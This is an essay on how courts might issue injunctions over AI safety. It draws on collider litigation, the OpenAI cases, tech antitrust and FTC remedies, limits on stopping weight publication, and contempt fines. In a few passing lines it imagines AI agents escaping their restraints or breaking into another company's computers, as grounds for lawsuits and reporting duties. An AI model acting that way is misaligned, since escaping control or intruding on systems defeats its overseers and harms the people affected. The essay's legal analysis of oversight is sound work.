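
In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge should have done if the collider suit had gone further. He argues that the normal analysis of a preliminary injunction "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet.

Posner's formula works for any finite loss, however large. But if a judge treats the destruction of humanity as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the left side infinite and the plaintiff always wins. A plaintiff could then stop any project by describing a bad enough disaster. The judge could avoid this by treating very small probabilities as zero, but would then refuse every order against real dangers whose probability is that small.

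The evidence is also a problem. Johnson points out that every possible expert on the collider had a personal stake in the answer, because they either wanted a career in physics or feared falling into a black hole. A judge cannot work through the physics without expert help, and the facts that would settle the question would be inside the black hole, where the court could not get them.

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety claim instead of trying to settle the science. A judge can consider whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether the people responsible were credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence affected their conclusions. He meant this approach to apply to other technologies as well, and listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the threats courts might face.

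Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point mathematically in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so the quality of the report matters more than its estimate.

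Judges are used to examining experts' methods and incentives, so Johnson's approach would be practical. But it might not distinguish dangerous AI models from safe ones, because nearly every company would look biased. Developers test their own models under pressure to release them, and they pay or employ most of the people who know those models best. The approach would be most useful for comparing companies, because a developer that had let independent experts test its model could answer a charge of bias much better than one that had not.

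In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner addressed the problem of infinite loss by putting the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. If the chance of extinction is one in 10 million each year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, which a court or regulator can weigh against the benefits of an experiment. But both numbers are close to guesses, and many people would reject any price for human extinction.

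Another reply is that a plaintiff should have to explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be. Germany's Constitutional Court took this view in 2010, when it refused a complaint about the collider. This requirement rules out pure speculation, but a plaintiff in an AI case could meet it by citing incidents in which a company's agents had already escaped their restraints.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more broadly to extreme caution, arguing that refusing to act carries its own risks. An AI company could argue that people would die because a delay postponed medical discoveries, or that a delay would leave a less careful country in the lead. A judge who must take seriously a remote catastrophe that the plaintiff describes must do the same for one that the defendant describes. This objection seems right, but the two risks may not be equal, so the judge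 would still have to compare them.

Physicists defending the collider could point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence that a new model is safe.

### Two attempts to restrain OpenAI

Judges have so far found AI cases easier when the harm is smaller and more familiar. In April 2026 Jane Doe won an order to keep her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account locked, while in March 2025 Musk failed to get one to stop OpenAI from restructuring. The quality of their evidence explains much of the difference.

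In *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), Doe swore that she had personal knowledge of the facts and could testify to them. Some of her best evidence came from OpenAI, because her ex-boyfriend had blind-copied her on his emails with the company. According to her lawyers' filing, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026), OpenAI at first rejected his appeal against the August 2025 shutdown of his account, then apologized for the inconvenience when it restored the account. When Doe reported him in November 2025, OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she then heard nothing more.

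The danger was also immediate. The man had left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, according to the application. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges. On 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. Doe needed only a reasonable probability of success, which probably mattered because courts have not settled when an AI company is liable for what a user does to someone else. But her lawyers could argue that suspending one account would not harm OpenAI. California's Supreme Court has held that a judge must grant an injunction when refusing it would do great harm to the plaintiff and granting it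 would do little harm to the defendant.

OpenAI's main objection was that cutting a user off from ChatGPT for every purpose would violate the user's First Amendment rights. Its lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that banned registered sex offenders from social media.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that OpenAI could have banned the man on its own, but a court order to do so raises a constitutional question, and the man was not there to defend himself. Volokh's research assistant attended the hearing and reported that the judge did not discuss the user's rights. Volokh also doubted the significance of a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which was offered as evidence. He thought it was probably about the man's theory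 that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus, not a plan for violence. A plaintiff's sworn evidence can still be misleading, and emergency hearings leave little time to check it.

Judge Kahn granted only part of Doe's request. She had asked him to make OpenAI notify the police and warn other people the man might be targeting, but the order, as Bloomberg Law reported it, required neither. The press covered the April hearing but apparently not the one on 6 May, so it is unclear whether the lock became a longer injunction.

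Musk's request was much broader. He had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and given it more than $44 million, and he wanted to stop any step toward turning it into a for-profit company. His company xAI alleged that OpenAI was telling investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, and it wanted that stopped too.

xAI's evidence for the investor claim was three news articles. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave them little weight because they were hearsay, meaning secondhand statements that a party offers as proof that something is true. A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but xAI could not produce a sworn statement from a single investor to confirm its theory. Altman, meanwhile, had sworn that the story was false. He said OpenAI had only told certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. And xAI had raised more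 than $11 billion, which made it hard to claim irreparable harm.

Musk's claim about the nonprofit was stronger. He had emails in which Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and later said he was still enthusiastic about that structure. But no contract or other document set conditions on Musk's gifts, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit company. The judge called Musk's chance of success a "toss-up" and denied the injunction.

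The judge was sympathetic to Musk on the other three factors, but her view of all three depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. If they had, she wrote, an injunction would serve the public interest and the balance of hardships would favor him. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm. But a week after the hearing, Musk offered to buy OpenAI's assets for about $97.4 billion, and she noted that this undermined his claim of such harm.

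Under Posner's formula, an even chance of winning might have been enough for Musk, because when P is 0.5 the judge should grant the order if the plaintiff's harm is greater than the defendant's. The Ninth Circuit's sliding scale also allows an order when the plaintiff is less than likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers described that rule in her decision but still held Musk to a "high burden". According to Fortune (2025), she rarely granted such orders and, as of February 2025, had last issued a preliminary injunction in 2020, in Epic's case against Apple. The harm to OpenAI could also have been large. Four weeks after the ruling, it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, and SoftBank, the lead investor, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

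A company's own records, such as test results and incident reports, are likely to support a request for an emergency order over AI safety better than any number of news stories about the company. Sworn statements from employees would also help. Florida's motion relies partly on press reports, so OpenAI may attack it as the judge attacked xAI's evidence. Delay can also hurt a request, as it did when xAI waited too long to challenge Minnesota's law.

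Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk a trial in the fall of 2025 on his main claim, because of the public interest at stake. By the time the trial began in the spring of 2026, OpenAI had finished restructuring, with the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nine-member advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

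That deadline had played no part in her 2025 injunction ruling. She later refused twice to end the case over the deadline because, on Musk's account of events, his claims fell within the three-year limit, according to the Daily Journal. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Decoder (2026) reported.

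## What courts have ordered technology companies to do

Judges have ordered technology companies to stop a practice, open their systems to rivals, admit inspectors, delete AI models and keep records. Some of these orders came from settlements with a regulator. Few of the orders concern AI safety, but an AI safety order would probably demand some of the same things.

### Stopping a practice: Google search

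In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution deals. The Justice Department and the states suing Google asked Mehta to make the company sell its Chrome browser and stop paying other companies to make Google the default search engine. He refused both requests on 2 September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he also rejected a proposal that could have forced a sale of the Android operating system later.

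The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Judge Mehta signed on 5 December, bans Google from making exclusive deals. Google may not require a phone maker to install its search app or Chrome in order to get the Play Store, or pay a phone maker to leave out a rival's product. Its paid distribution deals can last no more than a year. The judgment took effect in February 2026 and runs for six years.

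Mehta applied these bans to generative AI, although the government had sued two years before ChatGPT existed. Google had objected that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta answered that without the bans, Google could use its power in search to dominate chatbots too. Google therefore can't require phone makers to take its Gemini app to get the Play Store. A plaintiff in an AI safety case could use similar reasoning to ask for an order that covers a company's next model as well as the one that caused harm.

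The parties then disagreed about what counts as an AI product. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the government's definition covered anything that uses generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's might have left out some of its own chatbots. Mehta's definition covered products for which one of the main functions is answering questions on many topics from a broad range of public information. A judge would find it harder to define a "dangerous model". California's 2025 AI statute avoids that problem by counting the computing operations used in training, which are easy to check but a weak indicator of what a model can do.

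In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. She instead ordered the company to open up that technology, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026), who works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, argues that judges, including Brinkema, have let Google keep its most dangerous competitive weapons. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three federal attempts to break up large technology companies. This record is discouraging for anyone who wants a judge to halt AI development, because a halt would be at least as drastic as a breakup.

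Both sides appealed the search case. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google argues that it won by competing on the merits and that doing so is never illegal (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also told Mehta that the government's compliance proposals go beyond his order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

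### Opening a system to rivals: Microsoft

Mehta also ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with approved competitors, and said that companies including OpenAI should have no trouble staying approved. This kind of order is harder to enforce than a ban because the company must do work it would rather not do, and may do it badly or, as Microsoft did, slowly.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out an order to split it in two. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and some of the states. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the terms in a consent order, the *Final Judgment* (2002).

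The order barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software. It also required the company to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange data with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's own. But competitors could not use the protocols without accurate technical documentation, and Microsoft struggled to write it.

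The order was due to expire in November 2007. In 2006 the Justice Department asked for two more years of protocol licensing because of the poor documentation, according to Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft*. In January 2008, Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other terms too, because Microsoft still had not finished the documentation. The parties later agreed to extend the order by another 18 months. It ended on 12 May 2011, after eight and a half years.

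The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the order with more innovation and more choice for consumers, but the department was judging its own work. The law professor William Page and his coauthor Seldon Childers called protocol licensing by far the most troublesome part of the settlement. Windows still ran on roughly nine out of ten personal computers when the order expired. Defenders of the order note that Google, Firefox and Apple all grew in those years, and argue that without oversight Microsoft might have used Windows to hold them back. This seems plausible, but the growth of the web and smartphones would have weakened Microsoft anyway, so it is hard to say how much credit the order deserves.

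An order to document an AI model for outside testers could face similar delays. Microsoft's protocols were still useful to competitors after years of delay, but an AI developer might replace its model before finishing the documentation.

### Accepting inspectors: the technical committees and Facebook

Judges don't have the time or expertise to check a software company's work themselves. The Microsoft order created a committee of three technical experts who could read the company's source code and interview its employees. Mehta used that committee as a model for a committee of five to monitor Google.

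The Justice Department, one group of states and Google each choose a member of the Google committee, and a majority of those three picks the other two. Members may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, unless the court approves. They also may not work for either while on the committee or for a year after they leave. They can interview staff, copy documents and study Google's source code and algorithms. Google pays them, and failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. If members suspect a breach, they must tell the government immediately, but they may not speak publicly about their work.

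A similar committee for an AI company would need people who understand how to train and test advanced models. Many of them work for the company or its rivals, so a conflict-of-interest rule like Google's would exclude many qualified people.

Companies sometimes resist inspectors. In 2013 a federal judge who had found Apple liable for fixing e-book prices appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to monitor the company. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview executives, but an appeals court upheld the appointment in 2015. The law also limits what a judge can delegate. In 1998 an appeals court canceled the appointment of the law professor Lawrence Lessig as a special master in an earlier Microsoft case, because the judge had handed him the central questions in the dispute.

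Outside inspectors can also miss problems. In 2012 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection law, over claims that it had misled users about privacy. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to maintain a "reasonable" privacy program, with outside assessments every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that Facebook's privacy controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data about millions of its users.

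The FTC (2019) concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. It alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page explaining that apps used by a person's friends could collect that person's information. The sharing continued, in some cases until at least June 2018. Facebook's $5 billion settlement was a record for a privacy case but equaled a little more than a month's revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the business incentives that had caused the violations.

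The new order lasts 20 years. Facebook has to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and a committee of independent directors oversees its privacy program. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter and faces civil and criminal penalties for false certification. The assessor has to gather its own evidence and can't rely mainly on what managers say. It reports to the directors' privacy committee every quarter, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

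In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with this order either, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy program. Meta disputed the claim. The assessor did find problems this time, which suggests that the stricter inspection rules helped.

An AI safety order could copy these duties almost word for word. For example, it might require a company to review the dangers of each model before release and its chief executive to certify the review personally.

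### Deleting data and models: Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid

The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy AI models they built with data they should not have had. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition software. According to the FTC, Everalbum turned on face recognition for most users without asking and broke its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts.

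The FTC's 2021 settlement order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", whereas the commission had let earlier violators keep such technology.

The FTC relied largely on Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, to show that it had complied. The company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It also had to file a compliance report after a year. The FTC agreed to release the report after the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for it to be public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The published version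 is redacted, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company complied.

The next case involved WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app collected information from children without proper parental consent. A federal court approved the settlement in March 2022. WW had 90 days to delete any models built with the children's data and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022). An executive who lies in such a statement could go to prison.

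In 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* describes a five-year ban on the chain's use of the technology. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It could not easily check whether those companies had complied.

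The words "in whole or in part" would be severe if applied to a large language model. Developers have no reliable way to remove one source's influence from a trained model, so a small amount of unlawful data could require deleting all of it. Judges would probably hesitate to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars, especially if the company could pay for the data or stop using it. They might hesitate less if the model itself were dangerous. Even then, deletion would work only if the developer still controlled every copy, which it would not if thousands of people had downloaded the model.

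### Preserving evidence: OpenAI's chat logs

The New York Times and other news organizations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI never told her that it would do so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

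OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and argued that it overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people who were not parties to the case. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told users that the company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not business customers who were on the Enterprise plan or whose data OpenAI never stored.

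Wang assured OpenAI that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On 26 June Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. He thought Wang could reasonably infer that some users delete their chats because they use ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). This was a thin basis for keeping so many other people's conversations, but destroying records, unlike keeping them, cannot be reversed.

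The parties agreed to end the duty to save new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organizations had identified. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to record the cost and privacy burden of such an order, because judges will narrow it if they see evidence of these burdens.

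In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that she later refused to reconsider, citing the existing privacy safeguards.

Orders like this to preserve evidence could be useful in AI safety cases, because when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the developer's logs may be the only complete record. A judge can also issue one without applying the four-part test for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff has to show that the records matter to the case and might disappear, which is much easier than showing that a disaster is likely.

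### What made these orders work

The order to keep logs was easy to enforce because OpenAI either kept them or didn't. Facebook's 2012 duty to run a "reasonable" privacy program was much harder to check, since Facebook and the FTC could disagree for years about what was reasonable. The 2019 settlement kept some broad duties but added specific ones, such as reporting any breach that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it.

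The judgment's deadlines give the court regular chances to notice a problem. Google had 30 days to name a compliance officer, and the technical committee reports to the government every three months for the first three years. The Justice Department and the states must also file a status report with the judge 90 days after the judgment takes effect. If the Justice Department and the states find evidence that Google broke the judgment, they can return to court up to four years after it expires and ask for it to apply for at least four more years.

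Inspectors cannot force a company to do good work. The committee inspecting Microsoft was in place for years, and the documentation was still inadequate. But the committee's engineers could recognize this, which gave the judge the evidence she needed to keep the order in force. Without them, Microsoft could have handed over thousands of pages and said it had finished.

A well-drafted AI safety order might therefore name the tests a developer must run, give an outside assessor access to the model, and require the developer to report an escape within a few days. Its main weakness would be that a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. A broader duty to make the model "safe" would cover more dangers but be much harder to enforce.

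### What judges find hard to order

Judges know this field less well than the companies they regulate. In his September 2025 decision, Mehta complained that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he did not consider a judge's strength. He had heard hundreds of hours of testimony before entering the judgment. He was also "wary of being called in as a referee" on the judgment's details, and doubted the parties' promise to bring him only the most important disputes. An AI case would probably be harder, because the technology could change more than once between the trial and the order.

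Rule 65(d) also limits what a judge can write, because it requires an order's terms to be specific. The government wanted to forbid Google from retaliating against companies that dealt with its rivals and from circumventing the judgment. Mehta rejected both bans as too vague (opinion excerpted in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*). Without these bans, a company can more easily obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose, as Apple did in the Epic case until the judge held it in contempt.

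In 2018, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program. The court found that the order did not prohibit any specific practice, and that a judge could not decide whether LabMD had violated it without inventing a standard. An order to run a "reasonable" AI safety program would be open to the same objection. A plaintiff could respond by borrowing an existing standard, such as the safety framework that California requires a large developer to publish.

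### Can a court forbid the publication of a model?

A developer that wants to publicly release its model's weights could argue that an order stopping it violates the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified such a restraint.

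In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction to prevent a catastrophe. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government had sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. Warren reasoned that a mistake in the government's favor would restrict the magazine's freedom to publish, while a mistake in the magazine's favor could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His reasoning resembles Posner's formula with an enormous harm on one side.

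The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine ran the article in November.

The case gives limited support to an order against publishing a dangerous model. Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data and specifically allows the government to seek an injunction. Congress has passed no similar law for AI weights. The order also failed as soon as someone else published the information. Weights may be easier to contain than a bomb design, because a rival cannot work them out from public sources, but a single leak would make an order useless.

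The best reply to the prior restraint argument is that publishing weights gives people a system they can run as well as information. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did. An order against publishing weights should be easier to uphold, because almost nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

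Developers can argue that researchers study model weights and share them to communicate scientific results. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. In May 2025, in a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that even a chatbot's words are speech.

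An order that delayed the release of a model's weights until the company finished specific safety tests would be easier to defend if it let the company publish its research and describe the model in the meantime. If weights are speech, the order would still be a prior restraint, so the company would want a short deadline and a quick appeal.

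## How contempt makes a company obey

An order to test a model or delay its release is useful only if the developer obeys it. When a company disobeys, the side that won the order usually asks the judge to hold it in civil contempt. Microsoft in 1997 and Apple in 2024 both insisted they had complied, but their opponents asked for contempt. Apple's case has reached the Supreme Court, and the outcome will affect how precisely judges have to write orders against AI companies.

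### What the winning side has to prove

The order must be specific enough for the company to know what it may not do. The side that won the order must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A trivial slip isn't enough. The company can answer that it took every reasonable step to comply, or that it cannot comply. A developer that had already published its model's weights could not retrieve every copy, so a judge could not use fines to make it do so.

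The company can also argue that the order was unclear. The Supreme Court set the test for that defense in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). After a bankruptcy court wiped out Bradley Taggart's old debts, former business associates pursued him for legal fees, believing that the court's order did not protect him from their claim. The Supreme Court held that a judge may find civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. It rejected both a rule excusing anyone who sincerely believed they were obeying and a rule treating every violation as contempt, however reasonable the mistake.

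A developer could therefore be held in contempt even if its managers honestly misread a plain order. It could avoid contempt if a reasonable reader might have understood the order as they did. The Court added that bad faith can justify sanctions.

### Pressure or punishment

A court can impose a civil contempt sanction without a jury because the sanction either compensates the other side or ends when the company obeys. A fixed fine paid to the government for past disobedience does neither, so it counts as punishment. A company facing a serious fine of this kind is entitled to a jury trial.

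The Supreme Court explained the difference in *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). During a coal strike in 1989, a Virginia judge ordered the miners' union to stop blocking roads and threatening workers, among other things. He announced that he would fine the union $100,000 for each violent violation and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. He imposed more than $64 million in fines and ordered the union to pay about $52 million of that to the state and two counties. The Supreme Court threw out the $52 million because those fines were criminal and the union had not had a jury trial. Announcing the amounts in advance did not make the fines civil, since the union could not reduce a fine once the judge had imposed it.

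A judge who announced a $50 million fine for each unsafe AI release would probably run into the same problem. A daily fine for keeping a model on the market is easier to defend, because the developer can end the fines by withdrawing the model.

A federal judge who wants to punish a company for contempt must first ask prosecutors to bring the case and, if they decline, appoint another lawyer to do so.

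### How large a daily fine has to be

A daily fine works only if it exceeds what the company gains each day by disobeying. Suppose a judge orders a developer to withdraw a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and the model earns the developer $4 million a day after costs. The developer would still gain $3 million each day it disobeyed under a fine of $1 million a day, but would lose $2 million a day if the fine were $6 million.

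Even a fine of $6 million a day may be too small if customers who leave during the withdrawal never return. Suppose the test takes 30 days and the developer expects a lasting loss of $90 million. Keeping the model on sale earns it $120 million and avoids that loss, for a total gain of $210 million, or $7 million a day. The fine comes to $180 million.

The developer also keeps whatever it earned before the fine began, which is another $240 million if it takes 60 days to get a contempt ruling. A coercive fine can't recover this money, because the company cannot undo what it has already done. In *Leman v. Krentler-Arnold Hinge Last Co.* (1932), the Supreme Court let a patent owner collect the profits a company made by violating an injunction. It is less clear that a state could collect such profits when it sues over a danger to the public.

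In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court said a judge setting a coercive fine should consider factors including the harm that continued disobedience threatens, how well the sanction is likely to work, and the defendant's financial resources. The Court ordered the union to pay $700,000 outright and another $2.8 million unless it complied within five days.

A judge does not need to know a company's exact gain, because the fine can grow until the company gives in. In 2023 Twitter missed a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. A federal judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling daily. Twitter finished complying three days late and owed $350,000, which an appeals court upheld. That was a small sum for the company, but the fine for the 21st day alone would have exceeded the $44 billion Elon Musk paid for Twitter.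 In the example above, a fine that started at $1 million and doubled daily would pass the developer's $7 million gain on the fourth day.

### Microsoft's broken version of Windows

In October 1997 the Justice Department asked a federal judge to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. Microsoft had agreed to a consent order in 1995 that barred it from requiring computer makers to take another product in order to license Windows 95, but it was requiring them to install its web browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft relied on an exception that let it develop "integrated products". The company had earned about $3.5 billion in its latest fiscal year, or more than $9 million a day, so it could easily have paid the fine. Whether the fine would make it comply depended on how much it gained by forcing the browser on computer makers, which nobody could measure accurately.

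Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused to hold Microsoft in contempt because the consent order was ambiguous. In December he instead issued a preliminary injunction barring the company from requiring computer makers to take its browser along with Windows.

Microsoft then offered computer makers two alternatives to the usual package, an outdated version of Windows 95 or a current one that lacked the browser's files and did not work. Microsoft said the order required this. The Justice Department again asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. Jackson told the lawyers that uninstalling the browser from a computer had taken less than 90 seconds, and that Windows had kept working.

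In January 1998, before Jackson ruled on contempt, Microsoft agreed to let computer makers install the current Windows 95 with the browser hidden. The threat of contempt, and probably the embarrassment, led the company to agree without a fine.

In June an appeals court threw out the injunction. Jackson had issued it without giving Microsoft proper notice, and the appeals judges thought he had probably misread the consent order. When a court order is overturned, a civil contempt fine for violating it is generally overturned too, but a criminal contempt conviction can survive. An AI developer that expects to win its appeal therefore has less to fear from a civil fine than from prosecution.

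### Epic v. Apple

In 2020, Epic Games sued over Apple's control of iPhone apps. Apple requires apps to sell digital goods through its own payment system and usually takes 30%. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, reprints the main rulings.

Epic lost its antitrust claims against Apple, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard Musk's case against OpenAI, found that Apple had violated California's Unfair Competition Law by stopping developers from telling users about other ways to pay. Her injunction of September 2021 barred Apple from prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead customers to other payment methods. It did not mention commissions. Apple appealed, and the order took effect on 17 January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

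Apple then allowed links but charged a commission of up to 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of following one. Developers also had to pay a card processor, typically more than 3%. On a $10 purchase, a developer could pay Apple $2.70 and a processor more than 30 cents, which together exceeded the $3 that the same sale cost through Apple's system. Apple also banned ordinary buttons, kept the links away from the pages where people buy things, and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app.

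In March 2024, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction. After several days of testimony, she suspected that Apple was hiding how it had made its decision, so she ordered it to produce its internal documents. Apple claimed that legal privilege protected more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims. She later found that Apple had delayed to protect its profits.

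The documents showed that in May 2023 Apple had compared two plans. Under the first, it would charge no commission but restrict the links, which it expected to cost between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Under the second, it would charge 27% and lift most of the restrictions, at an expected cost of tens of millions. Apple ultimately combined the 27% commission with the restrictions. A June presentation predicted "very little developer adoption" if Apple gave developers a discount of only 3%.

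Phil Schiller, an executive who had sat through the trial, opposed the commission. Luca Maestri, the finance chief, supported it, and Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with Maestri. Staff working on the warning screen chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary".

Alex Roman, a vice president of finance, testified that Apple had not decided on the rate until 16 January 2024. The documents showed that it had decided in July 2023, and the judge found that Roman had lied under oath. Apple also said it had relied on a consultant's report about the value of its services. The report was dated January 2024, six months after the decision, and the judge called Apple's reliance on it "a sham".

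On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt. She permanently banned any commission on purchases outside an app, ended most of the other restrictions, and asked prosecutors to investigate Apple and Roman for criminal contempt. She set no daily fine, and Epic had not asked for money at that stage, but she ordered Apple to pay Epic's legal fees for the privilege dispute. Apple changed its American rules within days, though it also appealed. The ban probably worked better than a fine would have, because it took away the money Apple was making by disobeying.

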